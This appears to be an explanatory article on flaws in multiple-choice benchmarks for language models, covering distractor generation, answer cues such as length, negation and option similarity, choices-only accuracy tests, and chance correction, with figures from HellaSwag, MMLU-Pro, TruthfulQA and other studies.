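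The test seemed hard for machines at first, when people scored 88% and the best system 59%, but BERT-large soon reached 86.7%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT had mostly learned to recognise the small language model's writing. It scored 74.8% when given the endings without the opening, and still scored 60.4% when the words within each ending were also scrambled.

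Even with BERT itself as the filter, its accuracy on the old endings never fell below about 75%. Filtering can only choose among the endings that the generator wrote, so it cannot help if the classifier recognizes all of them as artificial. With endings written by OpenAI's first GPT model, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

The HellaSwag test used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It also added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. One wrong ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. On the full test of 70,000 items, people scored 95.6% and BERT-large scored 47.3%.

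Filtering can also select endings that are as good as the real one, since these fool a classifier too. On HellaSwag's video captions, BERT scored only 25.5% after filtering, but people scored only 60%. Workers then rated the endings, and the researchers replaced any generated ones that seemed realistic. People's accuracy rose to 94%, while BERT-large scored about 52% on the captions in the finished test, so much of the difficulty the filter had created came from endings that were also good answers.

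Some of these endings probably remain. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues had a language model check HellaSwag against rules for writing exam questions, and it flagged 18% of items as having more than one correct answer. The figure falls to 4% in GoldenSwag, a later revision. People can still score 95.6% on HellaSwag because they may prefer the real ending even when another is acceptable.

### When authorship gives away the key

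In both tests, a person wrote the correct option and a model wrote the wrong ones. A test-taker that can recognise machine-written text can therefore find the correct option without knowing the question. BERT's score on scrambled endings is strong evidence that this happens, since its input included neither the situation nor the original word order.

Larger models may be able to use the same cue without being trained on thousands of items. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the options from three tests, with a few examples to show the format. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag, the only one of the three tests with human-written keys and model-written distractors. The filter that had kept BERT close to chance on some endings in 2019 did not keep Llama 2, a 2023 model, from scoring well above chance.

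Three tests are too few to prove that authorship was the reason. HellaSwag also has much longer options than most tests, and a long ending contains more clues about the missing opening. A further experiment offers some support for the authorship explanation. Two of the models, Mixtral and Phi-2, scored higher on HellaSwag when they judged each ending separately than when they compared all four, so the individual endings must have contained something useful. It could have been style, but some endings are also implausible whatever comes before them.

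Balepur and colleagues recommend producing all the text in a consistent way. The simplest way to do this is to have the same model write the correct answer and the wrong options. But a model working from a document often copies the correct answer from it and invents the wrong options, so the correct answer may still read like the document. Having the model rewrite all the options together, without telling it which is correct, would reduce the difference in style. Someone then has to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the meaning of any option.

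SWAG offers a less obvious solution in its training data, which include 25,618 questions where the same program wrote every option and a person decided which was right. The researchers made such a question when a worker ranked a generated ending first and the real one second. The top-ranked ending became the key, and other generated endings were the distractors. The researchers did not add these questions to the evaluation sets, but the design would suit an evaluation well.

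The authorship cue matters most when options are sentences. Authorship leaves little trace in a mathematics test with numerical answers, because the number 18 looks the same whoever wrote it. Using the same kind of author for every option doesn't remove every cue. People wrote all the options in Visual7W, and the network still did well from the options alone.

### Distractors that are also correct

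A language model asked for wrong options close to the key can write some that are too close to be clearly false. Alhazmi and colleagues asked the open model Mistral for distractors to a question about what people commonly call H₂O, where the key is "water". It gave "hydrogen peroxide", "steam" and "ice", but steam and ice are also H₂O.

The clearest evidence on how often this happens in a major test comes from *BenchMarker*, in which Balepur and colleagues compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a revision that uses distractors written by language models and has up to ten options instead of four. The share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with distractors that were in fact correct rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but a model added the distractor "does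 not change", which is also correct.

These percentages come from a language model's judgements, which are imperfect. Across all the writing rules, the best judges agreed with human annotators about 81% of the time, while a judge that never found a fault would have agreed 74% of the time.

The number of options also explains much of the increase. If 10% of items with three distractors contain a correct one, and mistakes are independent, each distractor has about a 3.5% chance of being correct. At that rate, 27% of items with nine distractors would contain at least one correct distractor. The same calculation raises the share of items with an implausible distractor from 7% to 20%. The observed figures of 22% and 17% are slightly lower, so the new distractors may be no worse individually than the old ones. But adding options still raises the share of faulty items unless each option is more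 reliable, because one bad distractor is enough to spoil an item.

A language model that checks distractors can also misapply its instructions. When Byun and Choi tried GPT-4o as a judge, it sometimes marked distractors down for being incorrect, although its instructions were to reward this. It gave low scores to 123 of 700 cases, and 32 of these lost marks for this reason.

### Why lower accuracy is ambiguous

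Ten language models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. It would be easy to conclude that the new distractors are more tempting. But accuracy also falls when there are more options to guess among, and when more questions have two right answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *x* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If a share *d* of items has a second correct option, and a model that knows the answer picks either one equally often, its score with *k* options is

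*x*(1 − *d*/2) + (1 − *x*)/*k*.

With four options and *d* = 10%, a score of 79% means that *x* is about 77%. With ten options and *d* = 22%, the same *x* gives a score of 71%. So about half of the 16-point drop could have occurred even if none of the false distractors had become more tempting. This estimate is rough, partly because the two tests do not have identical questions.

Alhazmi and colleagues also use accuracy to judge distractors. They trained two small question-answering models, T5 and BART, and tested them with different sets of wrong options. On SciQ, the school science test, T5 scored 68.0% with the original distractors and 50.3% with those that GPT-3.5 wrote from similar examples. BART fell from 52.5% to 39.8%. On MedQA, T5 scored 21.8% with the original distractors and 21.1% with the new ones. It was barely better than guessing even with the original distractors, so the comparison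 is almost useless for that test.

The researchers interpret low accuracy as a sign that the distractors are closer to expert reasoning. Human difficulty ratings give this some support. However, their automatic check for distractors that are actually correct counts only exact repetitions of the key, which make up 0.1% on SciQ. They acknowledge that such surface checks have difficulty distinguishing a good distractor from a valid answer.

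An exact comparison can miss most distractors that mean the same as the key, as Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*. While generating distractors for 5,000 medical questions, they used a language model to look for candidates with the same meaning as the key. It found 652, only four of which matched the key word for word. The others included "thiamine" when the key was "vitamin B1". The problem arose in 222 of the questions, or 4.4%. This check looks only for synonyms of the key, so it would miss a different answer that is also right.

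Guo and colleagues study training rather than evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions and receives a reward for each correct choice. If the distractors are weak, it can earn rewards by elimination and learn little. Guo and colleagues measure a distractor's strength as its share of a model's wrong choices. For example, if the model answers incorrectly five times and picks the same distractor four of those times, that distractor's strength is 0.8.

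One experiment reduced MMLU-Pro questions to two options, the correct answer and one distractor, trained models on them, and tested the models on other questions with all ten options. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) scored 49.4% after training with the weakest distractors, 52.4% with random ones and 53.2% with the strongest. Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) scored 39.9%, 46.7% and 47.0%, respectively. Replacing the weakest distractors with random ones therefore improved scores much more than replacing random ones with the strongest.

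Next they built a procedure that repeatedly replaces an item's weakest distractor with a new one if the model being trained picks the new one more often. After seven rounds on medical exam questions, they trained models on the resulting questions and tested them on five medical tests. Average accuracy rose from 39.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2 and from 48.6% to 51.9% for Llama. Training with the original distractors raised accuracy to 40.9% and 49.5%, so the new distractors added about 1.7 and 2.5 points.

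This is better evidence of quality than a drop in accuracy on the altered questions, because the researchers measured the benefit on separate, unaltered tests. If most of the new distractors had been true, the training would have penalized correct answers and probably made the models worse.

The result does not carry over directly to evaluation. Distractors matched to one model's mistakes are useful for teaching that model, but they could put it at a disadvantage when it is compared with others. This doesn't always happen, since BERT-large was still the best system on HellaSwag even though it had served as the filter. It is safer to measure distractor strength with models that are not under test.

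An evaluator also needs to distinguish hard questions from flawed ones. The most direct way is to have people who know the subject answer the same questions. If their accuracy stays high while the models' accuracy falls, the new distractors are harder but still false. If both fall, as on HellaSwag's video captions before the workers' corrections, some of the distractors are probably true.

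## Cues in wording, length, position and similarity among the options

An item's wording or layout can reveal the key even when all three distractors are false and plausible. For example, the key may be longer than the other options, or it may be the only one that fits the grammar of the stem. These cues can arise whether the distractors come from a table, another document or a language model.

Educators keep lists of such faults. Researchers still use a rubric of 19 item-writing flaws that Tarrant and colleagues applied to nursing exams in 2006. Simple rules can detect many of these flaws. *Assessing the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions Using GPT-4 and Rule-Based Methods* (2023) found that a rule-based program caught 91% of the flaws that people had identified in 200 student-written questions, compared with 79% for GPT-4.

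Moore, Costello and colleagues (2024), in *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit*, combined both approaches and compared the results with human ratings of 271 questions from five subjects. Their program matched 94% of the raters' individual judgements. However, flaws were so rare that a program that never flagged anything would have matched 93%, so the results for particular flaws are more informative than the overall figure.

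### Position, length and wording

*Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* reports that in Spain's 2009 entrance exam for specialist medical training, the third and fourth options were correct more often than the others. The imbalance was gone a year later. A program can check for this cue by counting how often the correct option appears in each position. In a set of 500 four-option items, each position should hold the correct option about 125 times, and chance would rarely change that count by more than 20. A count of 160 would almost certainly mean that the software puts the correct option in that position too often.

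Random shuffling keeps position from giving away the right answer in most items, but it isn't enough for numerical options if the software always generates wrong answers both above and below the right one. A model can then rule out the smallest and largest of four numbers and score 50% on average by guessing between the other two. To prevent this, the software can first choose the right answer's rank at random, from smallest to largest, and then generate wrong answers that give it that rank. An evaluator can count how often the right answer has each rank, just as they can for each position.

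**Length** is another common cue. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* explains that writers add detail to the correct option to make it indisputable. For example, a question might ask why a router's light is red and offer the options "dust", "overheating", "a power cut" and "the router has lost its connection and is trying to restore it". The last option looks like the answer because it is much longer than the others.

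A program can easily compare option lengths, but it needs a threshold. Moore's human raters used two. For chemistry and statistics, they flagged a question only if the second-longest option was less than 80% as long as the key. For the other three subjects, they flagged it if the key was the longest option by even one character. They flagged 27 of 100 computer science questions under the one-character rule, which may mean very little, since the key of a four-option item has about a one-in-four chance of being the longest anyway. The rule is more useful for checking a whole set of questions. If the key is the longest option in 40% of four-option items, length is a cue even if no single item looks wrong.

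Students seem to benefit only slightly when the correct option is the longest. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, the average score was 66% on questions whose longest option was correct and 62% on the others. These were different questions, so part of the gap may have another cause. *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education* finds only a weak link between option length and how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones, and recommends using length to select questions for review.

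**Negation and hedging** can also separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the options for a question about routers are "they always fail in hot weather", "they never fail at night", "only old ones fail" and "they may fail if many devices share them". A test-wise student picks the last one, because a single exception would make any of the others false.

Matching against a word list finds "always" and "never" but doesn't show whether they matter in a particular sentence. Moore and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the context, but their program found only three of the nine computer science questions that raters had marked for absolute terms. A program can avoid this judgement by comparing, across the whole question set, the share of keys that contain a negation, a hedge or an absolute term with the share of distractors that do. A large difference is a cue whatever the words mean in each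 case.

Test-takers can rule out some distractors by grammar alone. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for medical teachers, gives the stem "The easiest way to get an update on medical information is". Four of the options are plural (books, medical journals, guidelines and newspapers), so only "the internet" fits the verb. The guide attributes such errors to writers paying more attention to the correct answer than to the distractors.

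A program can check for this automatically by attaching each option to the stem and running the resulting sentences through a grammar checker or a language model. It should reject an item if the key fits and some distractors don't. But this is difficult to do accurately. Moore's program found one of the five grammatical cues that the raters had identified and wrongly flagged four other questions.

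**Words shared with the stem** are easier to find. *BenchMarker*, by Balepur and colleagues, gives the example of an item that asks what you do in the evening if you return to work in the morning. The key, "leave work", repeats "work" from the stem. A program can drop common words such as "the", reduce the rest to their dictionary forms, and flag an item if the key shares a word with the stem that no distractor shares. On 47 healthcare questions, Moore's program flagged all four cases that the raters had marked and seven that they hadn't. False alarms matter less here, because the software can often remove the cue by choosing a distractor that contains the same word.

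**One item can reveal the answer to another.** For example, the question "Where was Henri Becquerel, who won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, born?" gives away the answer to an item that asks which year he won the prize. Generators that write several questions from one record or document can easily produce such pairs, especially if a language model adds background to the stems.

One item's stem can reveal the answer to another item. To find such cues, test developers can search all the other stems for an item's key together with the main name in that item's stem. The cue helps only a test-taker who sees both items. Evaluators usually give language models one item at a time, but they sometimes include a few solved items in the prompt as examples. Those examples should not come from the same record as the item being tested.

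### The odd one out and the option in the middle

Similarity among the options can also reveal the key. Suppose a question about a router has the options "turn it off", "switch it off", "power it down" and "hold the reset button". The first three mean the same thing, so if one were correct, all three would be. Since the item has only one key, the answer must be "hold the reset button". This happens when the software takes several distractors from a list of rewordings, or when a language model generates three versions of one wrong idea.

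The opposite cue arises when the distractors are all variations on the key. Suppose an item asks for the year, city and subject of a scientist's doctorate, and the key is (1912, Paris, chemistry). The software makes each distractor by changing one attribute:

| Option | Year | City | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1912 | Paris | physics |
| B | 1913 | Paris | chemistry |
| C | 1912 | Paris | chemistry |
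| D | 1912 | Warsaw | chemistry |

A test-taker can pick the most common value of each attribute. Three of the four options have 1912, three have Paris and three have chemistry. Option C has all three values, so the test-taker can identify it as the correct answer without seeing the question or knowing anything about the scientist.

The vote works because the key differs from each distractor in one attribute, while any two distractors differ in two. If all three distractors changed only the year, to 1911, 1913 and 1914, the vote would give no clue, but the item would no longer test the city or the subject. A better design gives the key (1912, Paris, chemistry) the distractors (1912, Warsaw, physics), (1913, Paris, physics) and (1913, Warsaw, chemistry). Each value appears twice and any two options differ in exactly two attributes, so no option is more similar to the others than the rest are.

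Educators call this a *convergence cue*. According to Faculty Focus, a website about college teaching, it usually appears when a teacher writes the correct answer first and then rearranges it to make the others. Most generators also start from the correct answer, and prompting them for distractors similar to it encourages the same kind of rearrangement.

The cue is less clear-cut in ordinary sentences. In one *BenchMarker* example, the options are "an abundance of fire", "absolutely zero snow outside", "a plethora of snow" and "frogs falling from sky". The key, "a plethora of snow", shares the idea of plenty with the first option and snow with the second.

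One calculation can test for both cues. If **u**ᵢ is the embedding of option *i*, its average similarity to the other *k* − 1 options is

*s*ᵢ = Σ cos(**u**ᵢ, **u**ⱼ) / (*k* − 1),

where the sum runs over every other option *j*. A program counts how often the key has the lowest *s* in its item and how often it has the highest. With four options, each should happen in about a quarter of items. The evaluator has to look at both counts, because a set with many items of each kind could have an average similarity that looks normal for keys and distractors alike. Embeddings can still miss some cases, such as an option that logically implies another without resembling it, so a language model should also check each pair of options for implication.

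### How TruthfulQA's options gave away its answers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions. They meant models to answer in their own words, and gave each question a list of true and false reference answers, many of them rewordings of one another, to help graders judge the responses. A multiple-choice version used these reference answers as options, usually one correct and four or five incorrect.

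The evaluation software originally computed the probability of each option separately, so a model never compared them. Later evaluators often showed a model all the options together, which let it use options that reword one another as a clue. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Two of the options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana, which mean the same thing, so neither can be the only right answer. A third option is that the song is secretly about drug use, which leaves the loss of innocence in children as the only option unrelated to drugs.

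In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja turned this reasoning into a small decision tree with two rules. One eliminates options that imply another option, and the other looks for the odd one out. The tree then guesses among the options left by whichever rule narrows the choice more. They calculated that it could score 79.6% on 256 questions without seeing the question text, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. That figure may be slightly too high because it depends on hand labels, some of which Turner later found to be wrong. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules instead, it scored 66.6%, still about three times the chance level.

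TruthfulQA's developers responded in 2025 with a version that has only two options, one correct and one incorrect, matched in format and length where possible. With two options, neither can be the odd one out. Nearly all the models they tested on both versions did better on the new one, so they concluded that models had probably not used the tricks much on the old one.

This is weak evidence, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 90% on the new version and about 84% on the old one. Even if it gained a few points from the tricks on the old version, it could still score higher on the new one.

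The two-option version of TruthfulQA has cues of its own. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and it scored 83%. This score may reflect knowledge of the world as well as differences in wording, because some options are obviously false even without the question, such as the claim that watermelons grow in your stomach.

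### Six surface features

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) isolated the wording by using six features that carry no direct information about whether a claim is true: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, their average length and how varied they are. The researchers computed these features for both answers to each of the 790 questions in the two-option version, then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to label each answer correct or incorrect.

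The classifier correctly classified 68.9% of answers it had not seen in training, against a chance level of 50%. It judged each answer separately, so this is not quite a score on the two-option test, where a test-taker can compare the answers. Its AUC was 0.715, against a chance level of 0.5. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

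Most of the cue to the correct answer comes from negation. A quarter of the correct answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the incorrect ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Removing the two negation features lowers the AUC to 0.592, while removing the hedging feature lowers it only to 0.707. Length matters little, since correct answers average 9.4 words and incorrect ones 8.6.

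Namjoo and colleagues point out that negation is often appropriate in a test of misconceptions. The natural answer to a question about a superstition, for example, is that nothing happens. This makes the cue hard to avoid, but a model that has simply learned to choose negative answers will still look more truthful than it is.

A further experiment suggests that classifiers learn the cue. The researchers trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers, each using the internal representations of a different language model. They tested the classifiers on 131 new questions about misconceptions. The false answers to these questions were longer and hedged, and they opened with a negation. One begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50%, the lowest at 26.7%. On 131 ordinary factual questions, all nine scored between 53% and 68%.

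The odd wording of the false answers in the first group may also have confused the classifiers. But when the researchers trained the same classifiers on a part of TruthfulQA with weaker cues, five of them did significantly better on that group, so the cues probably explain much of the failure.

The researchers ran the same six-feature test on 13 other datasets. Cues were strongest in two tests of whether models can recognise made-up answers, which language models had written:

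| Dataset | AUC |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA (made-up answers) | 0.973 |
| MedHallu (made-up medical answers) | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI (relations between sentences) | 0.641 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 0.588 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.542 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.509 |
| RTE (relations between sentences) | 0.500 |

In HaluEval QA, made-up answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. Without features related to length, a classifier's AUC for telling them apart drops to 0.544. HaluBench copied 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, so those examples have the same length cue. In MedHallu, word count alone gives an AUC of only 0.710, so the made-up answers also differ from the correct ones in other ways.

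Accuracy can be misleading in this kind of test. The classifier labelled 75% of OpenBookQA's options correctly, but labelling every option "incorrect" would also score 75%, because each question has one correct option and three incorrect ones.

A set with a low AUC can still contain cues. Namjoo and colleagues chose the features with TruthfulQA in mind, and their word lists are in English. The classifier also processes each option separately, so it cannot detect a grammatical mismatch with the stem or a word shared with it. It would also miss an option that differs from the others or falls in the middle of them.

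### Writing flaws in 12 benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues used language models to check 12 benchmarks against all 19 rules of the educational rubric, sampling up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. Four of the benchmarks consist of questions from student exams. Paid workers, researchers, experts or language models wrote some or all of the material in the other eight.

The exam questions had far fewer flaws, breaking 5% to 12% of the rules on average, depending on the benchmark, compared with 18% to 42% for the others. Educators regard a question with two or more flaws as unacceptable. By that standard, 25% to 64% of the questions in the exam sets failed, compared with 77% to 100% in the others. Among the eight sets that did not come from exams, SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from language models, had the fewest flaws.

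The table shows the commonest flaws, followed by those most likely to reveal the key, as percentages of items.

| Flaw | Student exams | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary text | 36 | 52 |
| Stem does not ask one clear question | 25 | 53 |
| Stem does not state the full problem | 11 | 61 |
| Implausible distractors | 11 | 56 |
| Unclear language | 6 | 54 |
| Grammatical mismatch | 5 | 44 |
| Logical cue to the key | 7 | 42 |
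| Options of unequal length | 15 | 31 |
| Convergence cue | 17 | 18 |
| Key repeats words from the stem | 4 | 9 |

Some of these figures reflect a test's format more than careless writing. HellaSwag's stems are unfinished passages, so 96% of them break the rule that the stem must state the full problem. This counts as a flaw under the rubric but doesn't help anyone find the correct option. Grammatical mismatches and logical cues matter more for answer leakage, and both are several times as common outside the exam sets as in them.

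TruthfulQA has by far the most convergence cues, in 76% of items, even though Turner and Kurzeja found that its keys tend to differ from the other options. Many TruthfulQA options repeat the same phrases from the question, and the judge may have counted any repeated wording as convergence. An evaluator who sees a high figure for this rule should read some of the items to see which of the two similarity cues they contain.

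Flawed items were generally harder for models. Ten language models took all the tests, and they averaged lower scores on items with two or more flaws in each of the 11 benchmarks that had both kinds of item. Cues should make items easier, so other flaws, such as unclear stems and second correct answers, probably had a larger effect. A benchmark's average score can therefore look reasonable even when some items are too easy and others are unfair.

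Removing the items with two or more flaws also changed the ranking of the ten models more than removing the same number at random did. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. However, Balepur and colleagues used the judges that agreed best with people for their audit, and on writing flaws that was Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it tends to pass items that it finds easy to understand, the new ranking would favour it.

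Agreement between the judges and people was limited. Balepur and colleagues measured it with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.53 on items from the benchmarks and only 0.33 on a separate collection of questions from college courses. On the course questions, it agreed with people on 86% of judgements, while a judge that never found a flaw would have agreed on 93%.

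The published scores imply that nearly four in ten of its flags on the benchmark items were false alarms, as were about seven in ten on the course questions, where real flaws were rarer. A flag from such a judge is a good reason for a person to look at an item, but deleting every flagged item would discard many sound ones, especially from a well-written set.

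## Measuring how much the options give away

Reviewers and word lists catch only flaws that someone thought to look for. A more direct test is choices-only accuracy, the share of items a test-taker gets right with the question stem hidden. The result depends heavily on the test-taker. A fixed rule such as "choose the longest option" is the easiest to run but detects the least. A language model given only the options can respond to cues nobody has listed, and a classifier trained on many lists of options usually detects the most.

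### Chance and luck

Raw choices-only accuracy is hard to compare between sets with different numbers of options. Suppose a test-taker identifies the key in a share *x* of the items and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is *A* = *x* + (1 − *x*)/*k*, and solving for *x* gives the *chance-corrected accuracy*,

(*A* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

The chance-corrected score is (*s* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*), where *s* is the raw score and *k* is the number of options. It is 0 at the chance level and 1 for a perfect score. A raw score of 30% becomes 7% with four options and 22% with ten. If items differ in their number of options, the average of 1/*k* over all items replaces 1/*k*.

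*CLADE* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved text, applies the same correction to five-option questions about which disease a drug treats. On facts missing from the drug's Wikipedia article, a small model scored 25.1%, or about 6.4% after the correction. The paper concludes that the model could answer only about 6% of these questions without guessing.

That interpretation assumes that the model either identifies the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A test-taker who can rule out two of the four options in every item and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average, or 33% after correction, without being sure of a single answer. The corrected score is useful for comparing question sets, but it doesn't measure how many items contain cues.

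Luck can also lift a score above chance. For *n* items with chance level *c*, the standard error of a random guesser's score is √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*). With 400 four-option items, this is about 2.2 percentage points. A choices-only accuracy of 32% is then more than three standard errors above the 25% chance level, and a random guesser would do that well less than once in 1,000 attempts. With only 100 items, the standard error is 4.3 points, and a random guesser would reach 32% about 7% of the time.

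A score near chance is less informative. With 400 items, a significance test at the 5% level will miss a cue that raises the true accuracy from 25% to 28% more often than not. Asking the same model each question 20 times adds little, because there are still only 400 different questions. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of medical questions about images, therefore averages the repeated answers to each item before calculating the uncertainty.

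An evaluator who tries many rules for guessing the answer from the options alone can find leakage where there is none, since about one useless rule in 20 will pass a 5% significance test. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best rule on half of the items and scoring it on the other half.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule picks an option by a single property, such as its length, its position or its similarity to the other options. It takes seconds to run, and if it scores high, the evaluator knows which property to fix. If the correct answer ties with other options, the rule should get only partial credit, so that the order of the options doesn't affect the result.

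*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) tested a frequency rule on MedMCQA, a large set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The rule picks the option that was most often the correct answer in the training questions. Of the 134,416 training questions, 64.5% share their correct answer with at least one other question. The rule scored 28.1% on 3,842 test questions, against a chance level of 25.0%. The standard error is 0.7 points, so the cue is real but weak (4% after correcting for chance). A similar frequency rule worked far better on Visual7W.

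If a frequency count includes the item under test, it also includes that item's answer. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest checking for this by scrambling the answer key of the items under test. If any of the values the rule uses change, the rule has had access to the answers.

When a rule scores at chance, the cue it uses is absent, but other cues may remain. A small classifier can combine several rules, as Namjoo and colleagues did in their audit of six surface features, but someone still has to think of the right features.

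### Prompting a model with the options alone

A language model can guess from the options without a list of features. The prompt contains the options, an instruction to choose the most likely answer and often a few solved examples to show the format. Results vary between models, so Balepur and colleagues take a majority vote of three in *BenchMarker*. When they used one model at a time, the ranking of the datasets usually changed little.

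A model that receives four options and no question may refuse to choose, so the evaluator has to decide how to score refusals. Suppose the model refuses 30% of the items and gets 40% of the others right. If refusals count as errors, it scores 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. If each refusal earns a quarter of a mark, the average for a random guess, it scores 35.5%, which makes it clear that the options hint at the answers.

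Some evaluators replace the stem with one from another item. Mantha did this in 44 runs with a model that compares each option with the stem, and accuracy averaged 24.2%, about the chance level. This is good evidence that the model relied on the stem, but weak evidence that the options contain no cues, because the frequency rule beat chance on the same collection of questions. An unrelated stem can also draw a model away from an option it would otherwise have chosen.

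Evaluators should also repeat the test as models improve. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models that reason before answering get higher choices-only scores than earlier studies found, but argues that these scores alone do not prove that a dataset is flawed.

### Hiding the document instead of the stem

Questions about a document also need a run in which the model sees the stem and options but not the document. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) compares ways of searching legal texts, using 300 three-option questions. The model answered 278 questions correctly (92.7%) without any legal text and 283 (94.3%) with the article that contains the answer. With passages from one of the search methods, it answered 289 correctly (96.3%). Accuracy on these questions is therefore almost useless for judging search quality,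 and the paper reports it only for completeness.

Because the runs use the same questions, the useful comparison is between the items whose results differ. The model got 21 questions right only with the retrieved passages and 10 right only without them. McNemar's test, a standard test for such pairs, gives

(|21 − 10| − 1)² / (21 + 10) ≈ 3.2.

Luck alone would produce a value at least this large about 7% of the time, so even this difference is not significant.

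A test can also mix questions that models can solve without the source with questions that depend on it. *OenoBench* (2026), a test of wine knowledge, has 1,601 questions of the first kind and 1,665 of the second, and labels them separately. Every model configuration scored 27 to 40 points higher on the first kind. The gap was also clear within three of the four difficulty levels, while the easiest level had only 13 questions that depended on the source, too few for a useful comparison. An average over the whole set would not show how much of the score comes from reading.

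Wang and colleagues tested 13 configurations of open models on six medical datasets of questions about images, giving the models different parts of the input. Average accuracy was 29.7% with the options alone, 54.0% with the question added and 62.6% with the image as well.

A model can score high without seeing the document by using cues in the options or what it already knows. With a public source such as Polish law, prior knowledge is the more likely explanation. With a private source such as a user's chat history, the model can't know the facts, so a score well above chance means that the options contain cues or that the answers are easy to guess from general knowledge.

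Another useful run gives the model the document and the options but not the stem. It detects items like the one about the router, where the key is the only option that appears in the document.

### Training a classifier on options without stems

A trained model can learn a question set's cues from many examples, while a prompted model has to work them out from one list of options at a time. As part of their case for free-text answers, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on each dataset's own training items and scored it on the test items. If a dataset had no training items, they split its test set in half at random, trained on one half and scored on the other.

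The table shows accuracy in percent, before and after correction for chance. YourBench is a tool that uses a language model to write whole items from documents. Here it was used to reproduce MMLU, and the chance level for its items is calculated for four options, as in the original.

| Test | Chance level | Choices-only accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
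| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| YourBench's version of MMLU | 25 | 61 | 48 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

The classifier's raw accuracy is similar on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but its corrected accuracy is almost twice as high on MMLU-Pro. MMLU's questions come from human exams, while MMLU-Pro has extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. The high score on YourBench's version fits this pattern, and Chandak and colleagues suggest that options written by language models make the problem worse. This is plausible, but the classifier learned from different items for each test, so the differences between tests are only approximate.

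Some cues are easy to see. In an MMLU-Pro item about which components of eukaryotic cells bacteria lack, the key lists six components and each of the other nine options lists three. In a chemistry item, nine options give a number with the unit J/K, and the key is "0" without a unit.

Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. That gives a corrected accuracy of 14%, compared with 34% after fine-tuning. Relying on prompting is more misleading for GoldenSwag, whose developers selected items from HellaSwag to reduce such problems. Prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scores 93%, higher than the 87% that Chandak and colleagues report for HellaSwag.

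Brown and colleagues found a similar contrast in questions about images and videos. They gave Qwen2-7B the questions and options without the images or videos. Before training, it scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so both sets looked free of cues. They then split each set into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every question had been tested. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, whose questions come from templates.

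The gain from training also helps to separate cues from prior knowledge. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice items correctly without seeing the image. Training Qwen2-7B on MMMU changed its score by less than a point, so Brown and colleagues attribute most of GPT-4o's success to prior knowledge. The gain depends on the scoring method, though. Their main score is the average probability that the model assigns to the key. When they counted only the model's top choice, the gain on MMMU was 5.4 points.

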